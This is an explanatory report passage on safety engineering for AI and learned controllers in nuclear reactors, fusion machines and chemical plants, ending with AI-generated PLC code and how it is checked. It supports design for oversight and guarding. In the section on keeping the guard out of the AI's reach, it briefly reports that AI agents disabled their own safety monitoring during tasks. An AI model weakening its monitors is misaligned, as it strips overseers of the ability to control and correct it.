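The governor allows the largest fraction κ of a requested change, between 0 and 1, that keeps the plant's predicted behavior within its limits. If the request is to cut power from 100% to 60% but the limits allow a cut only to 65%, κ is 35/40, or 0.875. In simulated power cuts of 5% a minute, the governor kept secondary-side temperatures within their limits, even with noisy measurements. Dave and colleagues designed it to improve normal operation, not to replace the protection system.

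A later simulation shows why that distinction matters. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a reinforcement-learning program chose power levels and maintenance for the same type of reactor, and a reference governor enforced a limit of 890 kelvin on one outlet temperature. In one test, the requested power would have broken the limit, so the governor changed the request. The temperature still exceeded 890 kelvin because the governor's fast model of the plant slightly underestimated the temperature response. If engineers know that such a model can be wrong by up to 5 kelvin, they can set the governor's limit to 885 kelvin. The test is still a good reason to add another safeguard that acts on the measured temperature rather than a prediction.

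### What an independent protection system adds

A protection system provides that safeguard. The accident rate is the number of demands a year times the probability of failure on demand. The table shows this calculation for a protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands.

| Trip demands caused by the controller | Failures that also disable protection | Accidents a year | Average time between accidents |
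|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | None | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 10 a year | None | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 0.1 a year | 1% | About 0.001 | About 1,000 years |

In the last row, one controller failure in 100 also disables the protection system, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty sensor. The accident rate is 0.1 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or 0.00101 a year. These shared failures raise the accident rate about as much as making the controller 100 times less reliable. A better protection system would hardly help, because even one that never failed on its own would leave 0.001 accidents a year from the shared failures.

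A rate of 0.1 demands a year is realistic for a good conventional control system. Under guidance for ONR inspectors, control equipment should normally get credit for no better than about 0.1 failures a year. Testing can support such a modest claim for a learned controller. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails no more than 0.1 times a year takes 46 years of operation without a failure. If 1,000 computers each simulate the plant at 100 times real speed, they can cover those 46 years in about four hours, although the result is only as good as the simulator.

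The figure for ten demands a year may be too pessimistic. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) found that the standard formulas considerably overstate the risk as demands become more frequent. Suppose the protection system fails because of hidden hardware faults, which technicians look for once a year. A fault then lasts half a year on average, so a failure probability of one in 10,000 implies 0.0002 faults a year. If people repair each fault once it has caused an accident, each fault can cause at most one, so the limit is 0.0002 accidents a year, not 0.001. This limit doesn't cover design errors in software, which can defeat the protection system on any demand that triggers them.

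The formula also assumes that the two systems fail independently. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* (2025), which reproduces guidance from the body behind IEC 61508, says that the multiplication is valid only if the protection system is adequately independent of the plant and its control system. Shared failures would more than double the accident rate in the table's first row if more than about one controller failure in 10,000 also disabled protection. At 0.1 failures a year, observing 10,000 failures would take 100,000 years, so engineers have to use the design to argue that the systems are independent.

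Separating the controller from the protection system starts with giving them separate sensors and power supplies. ONR also wants data to flow only from the protection system to the control system, enforced by one-way devices. Shared assumptions are harder to remove. If engineers use the same plant model to train the controller and set the trip limits, an error in the model could lead the controller to push the plant into a dangerous state that the protection system fails to recognize.

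ONR also asks whether control faults could take a safety system beyond what it can handle. For example, a relief valve sized for one inlet valve stuck open may be too small if three stick open. A learned controller with many outputs could produce a combination that nobody analysed, and the protection system could then work as designed and still fail to prevent an accident. Fixed limits on the controller reduce the worst disturbance that the protection system has to handle.

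### Wrong commands that look normal

Guards detect commands or states that break a rule, but they miss allowed commands that are wrong, because detecting those would require knowing the right command.

For example, a learned controller might raise and lower a reactor's power more often than necessary. Repeated heating and cooling fatigues metal, and Dave and colleagues give this fatigue as a possible cause of outages and accidents. If every temperature stayed within its limits, a guard that checks only current temperatures would allow every command and not detect the damage. Engineers could add a limit on the number of cycles, but only if they had anticipated this failure.

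Adelard describes two other kinds of monitor that might help. One, an out-of-distribution detector, checks whether the controller's inputs resemble its training data. The other uses signs of the network's own uncertainty, such as a confidence score it produces with each answer. Adelard advises against relying heavily on either. A detector built from the controller's training data can have the same blind spots as the controller, and engineers cannot use a confidence score as a probability in a reliability calculation.

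Engineers might respond by tightening the guard until hardly any wrong command could pass, but this would also remove much of the benefit of using AI. Suppose a learned controller uses 5% less energy than the conventional one, and the guard switches to the conventional one 80% of the time. The overall saving falls to 1%, which may not cover the cost of the extra equipment and approval work.

A guard that acts too often can also lose its users' support. When Auto GCAS was in development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. To set the timing, they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The system acts less than 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible, later than an alert pilot would.

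In a chemical plant or reactor, the guard can usually act earlier, because an unnecessary shutdown is less dangerous than a sudden manoeuvre in a fighter jet. Even so, an approver should ask how often the guard acted during trials and how many of those actions were necessary. Frequent action means either the guard is too strict or the controller is worse than its developers believe.

### Keeping the guard out of the AI's reach

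A guard is useless if the controller can change its limits or switch it off. OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A small neural network with fixed weights, whose only output is a valve position, can't tamper with its guard. The danger grows if a plant's owner gives an AI agent access to files, networks or maintenance tools.

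The guard should run on its own hardware, with no connection through which the AI can write to it. Changing a limit should require a person at the equipment, with a key or a similar physical control. These ordinary engineering measures also protect against human attackers and simple software errors, so the case for them doesn't depend on any view about AI systems' goals.

### Whether an operator can close the gap

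When a monitor detects a problem that no automatic backup can handle, Adelard expects control to pass to a human operator. Safety then depends on the operator noticing the problem, understanding it and acting in time. Experiments suggest that people are unreliable at all three when a machine normally does the work.

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved one step a second and report any double steps, which came 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. Someone supervising controller B would have a much duller job, with 1,440 commands a day and only one bad command a week.

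People can become less attentive when they have helpful equipment. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, users followed it in about 65% of cases, even though accurate instruments showed that it was wrong.

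Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found in 1993 that this effect depends on workload. People who had several tasks became much worse at detecting automation failures after about 20 minutes if the automation had been consistently reliable. People whose only task was to monitor the automation detected failures well. This is a warning for developers who want one small crew to supervise several reactors.

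A human supervisor also needs time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. These drivers only had to resume driving, whereas a plant operator also has to work out what has gone wrong.

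Students and drivers aren't trained reactor operators, and nuclear plants usually allow more time than a car does, so these percentages shouldn't go directly into a safety case. But they do show how much anyone relying on supervision would have to prove. If a controller's mistakes caused ten demands a year and an operator caught 59% of the mistakes, about four demands a year would remain. Reducing that to 0.1 would require the operator to catch 99% of the mistakes, including those that look normal.

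Boeing's designers relied on pilots to correct an automatic function on the 737 MAX called MCAS, which was conventional software, not AI. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wing seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle, and it used only one angle sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

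Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize such a failure and correct it within about four seconds. A 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee revealed that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests also left out the sensor fault. In the real aircraft, that fault set off several other warnings, which made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening.

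Boeing's later changes resemble the guards described above. MCAS now compares two sensors and stops if they disagree. It acts only once per event and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with their controls.

Bye cites the 737 MAX as an example of what can happen when people are overlooked because of a belief in technology. But he doubts that operators can step in after long periods of only monitoring. He suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. Deliberate errors seem better suited to a training simulator than to a working reactor.

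People can still save a plant from a failure that nobody planned for. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely. Operators have a better chance of saving a plant if automatic equipment has already put it in a stable state. They can then take an hour to find the cause and decide whether to return control to the learned controller.

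## Trying learned controllers in simulators and on working plants

Guards and operators can limit the harm from a learned controller, but finding out how often they have to step in takes a trial. Researchers usually start in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage, and then move to machines that are small or can tolerate errors. The reactor trials so far have been simulated or very limited. The long records of learned control come from a chemical plant and from the cooling systems of data centres.

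### A language model that moves simulated control rods

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, with 360 million weights, to change the power of a simulated pressurized water reactor. The model reads the current and target power as text and writes a position, a time and a speed for each of two groups of control rods. The KOMODO simulator then carries out the command and calculates the final power.

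The team trained three versions on different numbers of simulated examples and gave each 2,000 new tasks. Nothing checked or limited the commands before the simulator ran them.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target power | Within 5% | Errors above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 of 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 of 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 of 2,000 |

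More data cut the average error from about 10% to 0.6%. The paper also reports a worst error of under 2% for the best version, which can't be right because 53 of that version's 2,000 runs missed the target by more than 5%.

The best version succeeded every time when the requested change in power was 10% or more, but only 86% of the time when it was smaller. Nearly all of the 53 misses came from 75 runs in which the model moved both groups of rods at once, and only 23 of those runs ended within 5% of the target. The 97.4% success rate therefore depends on the mix of requests in the test, and it might be closer to 86% at a plant that mostly makes small adjustments.

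The absence of errors above 10% is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the earlier test-length formula, 2,000 runs without such an error give 99% confidence only that they happen less often than once in 434 commands. A controller issuing one command an hour could still make up to about 20 of these errors a year. Lee and colleagues say that errors this large would trigger protective action in a real reactor, and a good conventional control system causes roughly 0.1 demands for protective action a year.

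For comparison, the team also tried two simple rules that move the rods in proportion to the requested change. The first, with one setting, came within 5% of the target in 40.7% of runs. The second, with six settings for different sizes and directions of change, did so in 75.8%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that neither rule represents good modern control, and they have not yet published a comparison with stronger methods.

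The simulator also put the simple rules at a disadvantage. KOMODO accepts one command and returns only the final power, so no controller could use the result to correct its error. PID controllers rely mainly on this kind of feedback. It might have helped the language model too, since a second command could have reduced the error left by the first.

In the main experiment, the rods always started from the same positions. The team trained another version on two starting arrangements, and it came within 5% of the target in 99.6% of runs from the original arrangement and 90.3% from the new one. The largest errors were 10.5% and 21.2%, respectively. The difference arises partly because one group of rods in the simulated reactor is stronger than the other, but it still shows how much test results can depend on conditions that the headline figure leaves out.

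Producing invalid commands was a failure peculiar to language models. When the researchers adapted the model to accept a variable time window without changing its original weights, 52% of its answers were not valid commands. A conventional check can easily reject a malformed command, but it would pass a well-formed command for the wrong rod position, which is more dangerous.

Lee and colleagues present the model as a possible component of a system with monitors and other safeguards. They did not test sensor faults or abnormal operation, the conditions for which a reactor's owner would most want evidence.

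### Reinforcement learning in reactor simulators

Researchers have tried reinforcement learning at several levels of a simulated plant. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave it direct control of a microreactor's drums, which are cylinders that turn to absorb more or fewer neutrons. When the researchers added random noise to the power measurements, the learned controllers had lower error than a PID controller and used less control effort. Random noise is a fairly gentle test, however, because its errors tend to cancel out over time, unlike those from a stuck sensor.

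A more cautious design keeps the PID controller and adds a learned signal to its output. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* uses this design to help with difficult changes in a plant's operation. The learned signal is "feedforward", which means it acts in anticipation of a change instead of waiting for an error to appear. If engineers kept the signal small enough, the PID controller could correct for a bad one.

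In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, the salt-cooled reactor study from the previous section, the learned program sets power targets for conventional controllers. The reference governor checks each target, then three PID controllers move the rods and adjust the pumps. The simulated reactor produces 280 megawatts of heat at full power, must stay above half power, and can change by at most 5% of full power a minute. The largest cut the program could request, from full power to half, would therefore take at least ten minutes, which leaves time for a person or another system to cancel it.

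One of the three tests covered a simulated year, which is long for this research. No such reactor exists yet, so a detailed simulator stood in for the plant, while the control system used a faster, approximate model. This is better than testing a controller on the same model it uses to make decisions, and it exposed the temperature overshoot that the reference governor failed to prevent. However, the researchers built the fast model from the detailed simulator's output, so any behaviour missing from the simulator will also be missing from the fast model.

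Running the controller on industrial hardware brings a trial a little closer to the conditions in a plant. The University of New Mexico's *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (UNM-ISNPS, 2026) describes a programmable logic controller (PLC) running a neural-network algorithm that moved a simulated microreactor to power levels an operator chose. Students at Purdue University in Indiana also started up the simulated reactor remotely. Tests like these can reveal timing and communication problems that don't appear when the controller and the plant are parts of the same program, although the reactor's physics is still simulated.

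### An auxiliary rod in a working reactor

In July 2026, researchers used a learned controller on PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the experiment, which linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia in real time. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control loop, then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement-learning model. The system evened out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site had to move a control rod by hand.

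The AI moved a separate auxiliary rod and had no access to the reactor's three control rods. According to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a motor moves the auxiliary rod in the reactor pool, and a sealed plastic container at the rod's end holds foils of indium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. Purdue University's *AI/ML for a Digital Twin of the Purdue Reactor PUR-1* (2023) reports that the team finished installing and testing the rod in May 2023.

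The auxiliary rod has its own PLC, sensors and network connection. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way device, and the AI can send commands only to the auxiliary rod. Neither a wrong command nor a hacker who took over the AI could therefore move the ordinary rods or block a trip through this route. The reactor's own safety system could override the AI throughout.

The rod's effect on the reactor is also small. Theos and colleagues measured it by moving the rod in short steps while an operator compensated to keep the chain reaction steady. Their published curve flattens out when the rod is more than about 30 centimetres along its travel. Tomorrow's World Today compares the reactor's power to that of ten microwave ovens, or roughly 10 kilowatts. A large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, 300,000 times as much.

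These limits made the experiment easy to justify, because its safety did not depend on the AI being right. But since the controller could make only small changes to a tiny reactor, the experiment didn't show how it would handle a large change, a failed pump or a turbine that suddenly stops taking heat.

Few results have been published. The laboratory's announcement gives no running time, no error figures and no comparison between the learned controller and the ordinary control loop used before it. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) adds no measurements, and Theos and colleagues describe the equipment without reporting results from the July run. The laboratory calls the experiment a first, while Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls it a first for the United States. The experiment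 showed that a learned controller can be connected to a real reactor without giving it authority over safety, but it is not evidence that such a controller is reliable.

### What the simulator leaves out

Theos and colleagues give more detail on the practical problems of connecting software to a reactor. PUR-1 updates its data once a second, and sending the data with encryption took about 390 milliseconds on average, which leaves about 610 milliseconds for everything else. The models of power and reactivity finished in time, but the three-dimensional picture of the neutrons sometimes didn't, mainly because it took so long to draw. The team can update the picture less often, but the problem would be harder to solve for a controller that needed a slow calculation for every command.

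Remote control is possible at this pace because delayed neutrons make the reactor respond slowly to small changes. Measurements can still be lost in transit. During short gaps, the team's software uses a model of the reactor to estimate its current state, then corrects the estimate when measurements return. The longer the gap, the more the controller relies on prediction, so an approver should ask when it stops using the estimate and what the rod does then.

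The predictions are only moderately accurate, differing from the measured power by 9.2% on average. The team compared the two while operators twice raised the reactor from zero to 10% power, then to 65%, and brought it back to zero. Theos and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to poor calibration of the control rods' effects and to errors that build up as one model feeds another.

An error of that size matters if the software uses forecasts to decide which actions are safe. In a design for PUR-1 that Chatzidakis (2026) presented in March, rules narrow the possible actions and a neural network forecasts the result of each one left. The system discards any action forecast to violate a safety constraint, then scores the rest and takes the best. Suppose the limit is 65% power and the forecast for one action is 62%. If the true result is 9.2% higher than the forecast, power reaches almost 68%,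 and the system has approved an action it should have discarded. As with the reference governor, engineers could allow for the error by setting a lower limit.

Some of the trouble came from the ultrasonic sensor that measured the auxiliary rod's position. Its pulses sometimes bounced off nearby objects and produced false readings, so the team smoothed the signal and moved the sensor. A simulator would have included this fault only if someone had thought to add it. Otherwise, a controller trained in the simulator would have first received these false readings in the reactor. Theos and colleagues also warn that models trained on old or simulated data become unreliable when the reactor operates outside the conditions those data cover.

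Idaho National Laboratory (2026) lists PUR-1 and the Neutron Radiography Reactor as sites for future hardware demonstrations of ACORN, a microreactor controller that it has already tried in simulation. A useful report on those trials would give how long the controller ran, how large its errors were and how often a person or an automatic guard intervened.

### Fusion experiments

Learned controllers have done more demanding work in fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. The plasma can become unstable within thousandths of a second, so automatic equipment has to control it.

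In 2022, Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici, Jonas Buchli and colleagues published *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, a study by Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center. Their network set the voltages of the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, 10,000 times a second. Engineers there usually design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. A conventional controller created the plasma and handed over to the network, which then held the plasma in a series of shapes. In one experiment, it kept two separate plasmas in the machine for a fifth of a second.

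The team trained the network entirely in simulation and froze its weights before using it on the real machine. To prepare it for the differences between the two, they varied uncertain physical quantities during training so that the network could not rely on one exact value. They also ended a training run whenever the plasma entered conditions that the simulator modelled badly, which taught the network to avoid them. A reactor developer could copy both techniques, but the second works only if engineers know where their simulator is inaccurate.

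In 2023, Brendan Tracey and colleagues reported changes to the first version's training method that improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65%, and they tested the new controllers on TCV.

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Jaemin Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller trained to avoid tearing instabilities. These break up the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma and can cause a disruption, which ends the experiment abruptly. At DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, a network trained on past experiments estimated the risk of a tearing instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. The learned controller then adjusted the heating power and the plasma's shape to keep that risk below a chosen threshold, while conventional controllers carried out its commands. The plasma stayed stable in conditions where a comparison run without the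 AI had ended in a disruption. The result is promising, but it comes from a handful of runs that each lasted a few seconds.

The latest system is PACMAN, from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Princeton University. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that it worked in five different experiments on a real fusion system. People set the goals, and the AI makes the split-second decisions. No operator could overrule an individual command in time, so any protection against a bad command must also be automatic.

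A controller failure is less dangerous in a fusion machine than in a fission reactor because losing control of the plasma stops the reaction. The plasma has to stay hot and confined to keep fusing, and if it touches the wall it cools almost at once. Even a large machine holds only a few grams of fuel in its plasma. A fission reactor's core contains enough fuel for a year or more, and it keeps producing heat that has to be removed after the chain reaction ends. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6 or 7% of full power, or some 200 megawatts in a reactor that had been producing 3,000.

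A failed fusion controller can still do expensive damage. When a plasma collapses in a large machine, the heat and magnetic forces can harm the walls and coils, and future power plants will also contain radioactive tritium. In today's research machines, though, losing the plasma often only ends one experiment, so researchers can try a controller that occasionally fails. The results show that a frozen network can control fast, complicated physics on real equipment, but not that it would be reliable enough for a plant where failure is more dangerous.

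### A chemical plant and data centres

The best-known trial outside research laboratories took place at a Japanese chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. In January and February 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control equipment, operated valves for 35 days in a row on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The controller had to keep the product pure and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible, and the supply of that heat varied.

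Operators had been adjusting these valves by hand because PID and other conventional automatic methods could not do it adequately. The case resembles the tank example that Bye described and may be the same one. The learned controller worked through the plant's existing control system, so it didn't replace the plant's ordinary safeguards.

The company adopted the controller permanently in March 2023, after about a year of further use. Yokogawa reported that steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. Because the comparison is with people making occasional adjustments, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would save nearly as much where a well-tuned automatic controller is already in use. In 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its learned controllers were also working at a Saudi Aramco gas plant.

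Google introduced AI control of cooling in its data centres in stages, as regulators recommend for nuclear plants. In 2016, DeepMind used neural networks to advise operators on cooling settings, and reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. In 2018, it let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different combinations of settings and chose the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits.

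The local control system checked each choice against its own limits before acting on it. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, which passed control to conventional rules. The AI also discarded actions when its estimates of their effects were too uncertain. Google reported that average energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% as the system gathered more data. That improvement shows why owners like controllers that keep learning, but hours of operation with the earlier version provide little evidence about the safety of the later one.

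Savings can also shrink at a new site. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google tried a related system in two commercial buildings and saved about 9% and 13%. For an approver weighing benefits against risks, a 9% saving might not pay for the assurance work that a reactor would require.

### How far the operating hours go

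These trials provide far less evidence about rare failures than their successes might suggest. The table applies the earlier formula to the longest trials. It assumes that each trial had no dangerous failures, that it used one unchanged version of the controller throughout, and that its conditions matched those in future use.

| Record | Failure rate that 99% confidence can rule out |
|---|---|
| 2,000 simulated rod commands | More than one error above 10% in 434 commands |
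| 35 days at the chemical plant | More than about one failure a week |
| The same plant, if the controller has run continuously from January 2022 to December 2026 | More than about one failure a year |
| 46 years of operation | More than one failure in ten years |

Almost five years at the chemical plant would be about a tenth of the time needed to support a claim of one failure in ten years, which is the usual limit for conventional control equipment. The fusion trials add almost nothing, because a thousand two-second experiments last 33 minutes.

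Several plants could build up operating hours faster than one. If ten data centres each ran the same frozen controller for five years without a dangerous failure, they would have 50 years of safe operation between them. In practice, each site has different equipment and needs its own training, so their records can't simply be added together. Companies are also more likely to publicize the installations that worked.

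Reactor owners could gather some evidence before giving a learned controller any authority. In "shadow" operation, the learned controller reads live data and calculates commands, but the existing controller runs the plant and engineers compare their commands. Ten similar reactors would together produce 46 years of comparisons in under five years. This would expose plainly wrong commands, false sensor readings, and inputs unlike the training data.

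Shadow operation can't show how the plant would have responded to the learned controller's commands. If the learned controller calls for a valve to open slightly further than the existing controller does, the next readings still reflect the existing controller's choice, so engineers never see whether the small differences would have corrected themselves or grown. To find out, they have to let the learned controller act. The PUR-1 arrangement, with a weak actuator, a separate network and a protection system that the AI can't reach, is a sensible way to begin. Engineers could then widen the controller's authority in steps and treat the failure-free hours at each step as evidence for that step only.

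## Having AI write the control program

Giving a learned controller more authority could take years, because each increase needs its own record of safe operation. Engineers can avoid much of that wait by having AI write a conventional control program, which then runs without the AI.

The main advantage is that engineers have days or weeks to find a mistake before it can affect the plant. The PLC runs ordinary deterministic code that people can read and test, and the nuclear industry already has standards for it.

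Engineers can tolerate a model that often writes wrong programs if their checks are good. Suppose a model gets 160 of every 1,000 programs wrong, and the checks reject 95% of the wrong programs and none of the right ones. Engineers would accept 848 programs, of which eight, or just under 1%, would be wrong. A second check as good as the first would leave fewer than one wrong program in 2,000, as long as it didn't miss the same mistakes. These figures are shares of programs. The failure rate in service also depends on how often the plant triggers a remaining bug.

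A written program has some disadvantages compared with a learned controller. It contains only the responses its author put there, so if equipment fails in a way nobody considered, it keeps applying its rules. A learned controller might cope with such a failure, or might do something worse. A written program also can't handle tasks for which nobody can write adequate rules, such as controlling the distillation column at the ENEOS plant. A language model might find a rule that engineers had missed, but this has not been demonstrated.

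### From a requirement to a program

Most research on AI-written control programs uses Structured Text, a programming language for PLCs that resembles Pascal. Engineers call each cycle of a PLC a scan. The earlier tank example, with an added stop switch that must close the inlet, can show how a program is written.

The work starts with a requirement in ordinary language, such as "Hold the level at 2 metres, and close the inlet while the stop switch is on." This requirement is incomplete because it doesn't cover a failed level sensor. Engineers then restate the safety-related parts as formal properties, which can be read only one way. In this example, the property is that whenever the stop switch is on, the inflow command at the end of the scan is zero.

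Next, the language model writes the code, which might look like this:

```
IF StopSwitch THEN
    Inflow := 0.0;
END_IF;
Inflow := 10.0 - 0.1 * (Level - 200.0);
```

The last line is the tank's usual rule, with the level in centimetres, but it is in the wrong place. A PLC runs the lines in order and sends out the final value, so the last line overwrites the zero and the stop switch does nothing.

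The compiler accepts this program because every line is valid. A simulation of normal operation also looks fine because the level settles at 2 metres. The mistake shows up only if engineers turn on the switch during the simulation or use model checking to search for a state that breaks the property.

To repair the program, software sends the failed check back to the language model, which can move the first three lines to the end. All the checks then have to run again, in case the repair broke something else. Finally, an engineer reads the program alongside the requirement. This review may be the only chance to notice that the rule for a failed sensor is missing, because no automatic check tests for it.

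### Systems that generate and repair code

Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4PLC*, built an early version of this loop. A syntax checker and a model checker returned errors to the language model, and an engineer could step in. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Code Llama. The loop raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72%, and experts' rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10.

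*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides the work among several AI agents, which retrieve reference material, plan, write code, debug and validate. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o, this system produced verifiable programs for 68% of 16 easy tasks and 42.3% of seven medium ones. Zhang and de Sousa object that seven tasks are too few for a general conclusion (*Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model*, 2025).

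Each PLC maker also has its own dialect of Structured Text, and general-purpose models often mix them up. *AutoPLC* (2024) describes a system that gives the model examples and functions from the right vendor, then uses the vendor's own compiler errors to guide repairs. More than 90% of its programs compiled on each of two platforms, Siemens' TIA Portal and CODESYS, at an average cost of 13 cents per task. With Claude 3.5 alone, 27% compiled on TIA Portal and 58% on CODESYS. On the 23 tasks from Liu and colleagues, 78% of the system's programs passed formal verification.

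*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on running the program. The system reviews each draft against a checklist, compiles it inside the existing project, loads a test copy, sets its inputs and compares the outputs with the requirement. Any edit cancels all earlier results, so the program must pass again before the system can deliver it.

An experiment on 65 tasks, each covering one section of an industrial plant, measured what each check adds. The score is the average agreement, out of 100, between the generated program's outputs and those of a reference program. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, generation alone scored 23.1. The checklist raised this to 30.3, compilation to 43.7 and the running tests to 54.1. Much of the gain from compilation came from programs that previously would not run.

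One task from a coking refinery involved the same kind of mistake as the stop switch. The program had to output 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. The program from Liu and colleagues' system compiled, but if both conditions held, a later line replaced 2,500 with 500. The first draft from Tu and colleagues' system also wrongly gave 2,500 for low flow, but their running test caught the error and the model corrected it.

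### Programs that compile but misbehave

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of whether AI-written control programs compile and whether they behave correctly. The researchers collected 301 Structured Text programs, mostly from public code repositories, and two PLC engineers reviewed a written requirement for each. A language model then wrote its own version of each program from the requirement and the list of inputs and outputs, without seeing the original. The researchers ran both versions on identical inputs, compared every output after every scan, and counted any difference as a failure.

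The table shows the results for eight models. For the last column, each model wrote five candidates, repaired those that didn't compile, ran tests it had written and submitted the candidate that did best.

| Model | Compiled, one attempt | Right at every scan, one attempt | Right at every scan, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
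| GLM-5.2 | 89.0% | 79.7% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.4% | 71.1% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.1% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.1% | 58.5% | 73.8% |
| All eight | 84.9% | 74.6% | 83.3% |

On the first attempt, about one in eight programs that compiled failed the behaviour test. Having the AI write five candidates reduced the failures but used more than nine times as much text, and eight candidates did no better than five.

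These are small programs. The median original has two inputs, two outputs and 29 lines, and the median test lasts 15 scans. The models did much worse on longer programs, getting 87% right when the original had at most 20 lines but only 49% when it had more than 80. Splitting a large program into short blocks helps only if engineers check each block, because if 20 blocks each had an independent 87% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 6%.

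The researchers sorted 157 wrong programs from five of the models by their main error:

- *Updating outputs* (27%). The program sets an output in the wrong order or at the wrong time.
- *Arithmetic and boundaries* (22%). A formula or a limit is wrong.
- *Timing and call order* (16%). The program runs a timer before giving it the current reading, for example.
- *Resets and priorities* (10%). The wrong command wins when two conflict.
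- *Memory* (9%). The program loses or overwrites a value that it should keep between scans.
- *Detecting changes* (8%). The program misjudges when a signal has just switched on or off.
- *Starting values* (6%).
- *Rounding* (2%). Some of these differences may be harmless.

GPT-4o made an ordering error in a program that moves four stored values along by one place. The original program starts from the far end, so each value moves before another replaces it. GPT-4o's version starts from the near end, so it copied the new value into all four places at once. Two scans later, a reset made the two programs' outputs match again.

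A brief error like this is easy to miss. Chen and colleagues missed 98 of the 157 wrong programs when they compared only the outputs at the end of each test, and 34 when they checked every fifth scan. In another program, a timer error turned a light on one scan late. That delay hardly matters for a light, but a fully open inlet can overflow the tank before the next scan.

### How many mistakes get past the checks

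Language models can write faulty tests for control programs. In a pilot on 24 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues ran the models' tests on the original programs, which were correct by definition. Of the 138 sets of tests that ran reliably, only 75 accepted the original in full, and the other 63 would have rejected a correct program. A model that writes both the program and the tests can also misread a requirement the same way in both, so the tests miss the mistake. Tests for a safety-related program should therefore come from someone else, or at least from a separate reading of the requirement.

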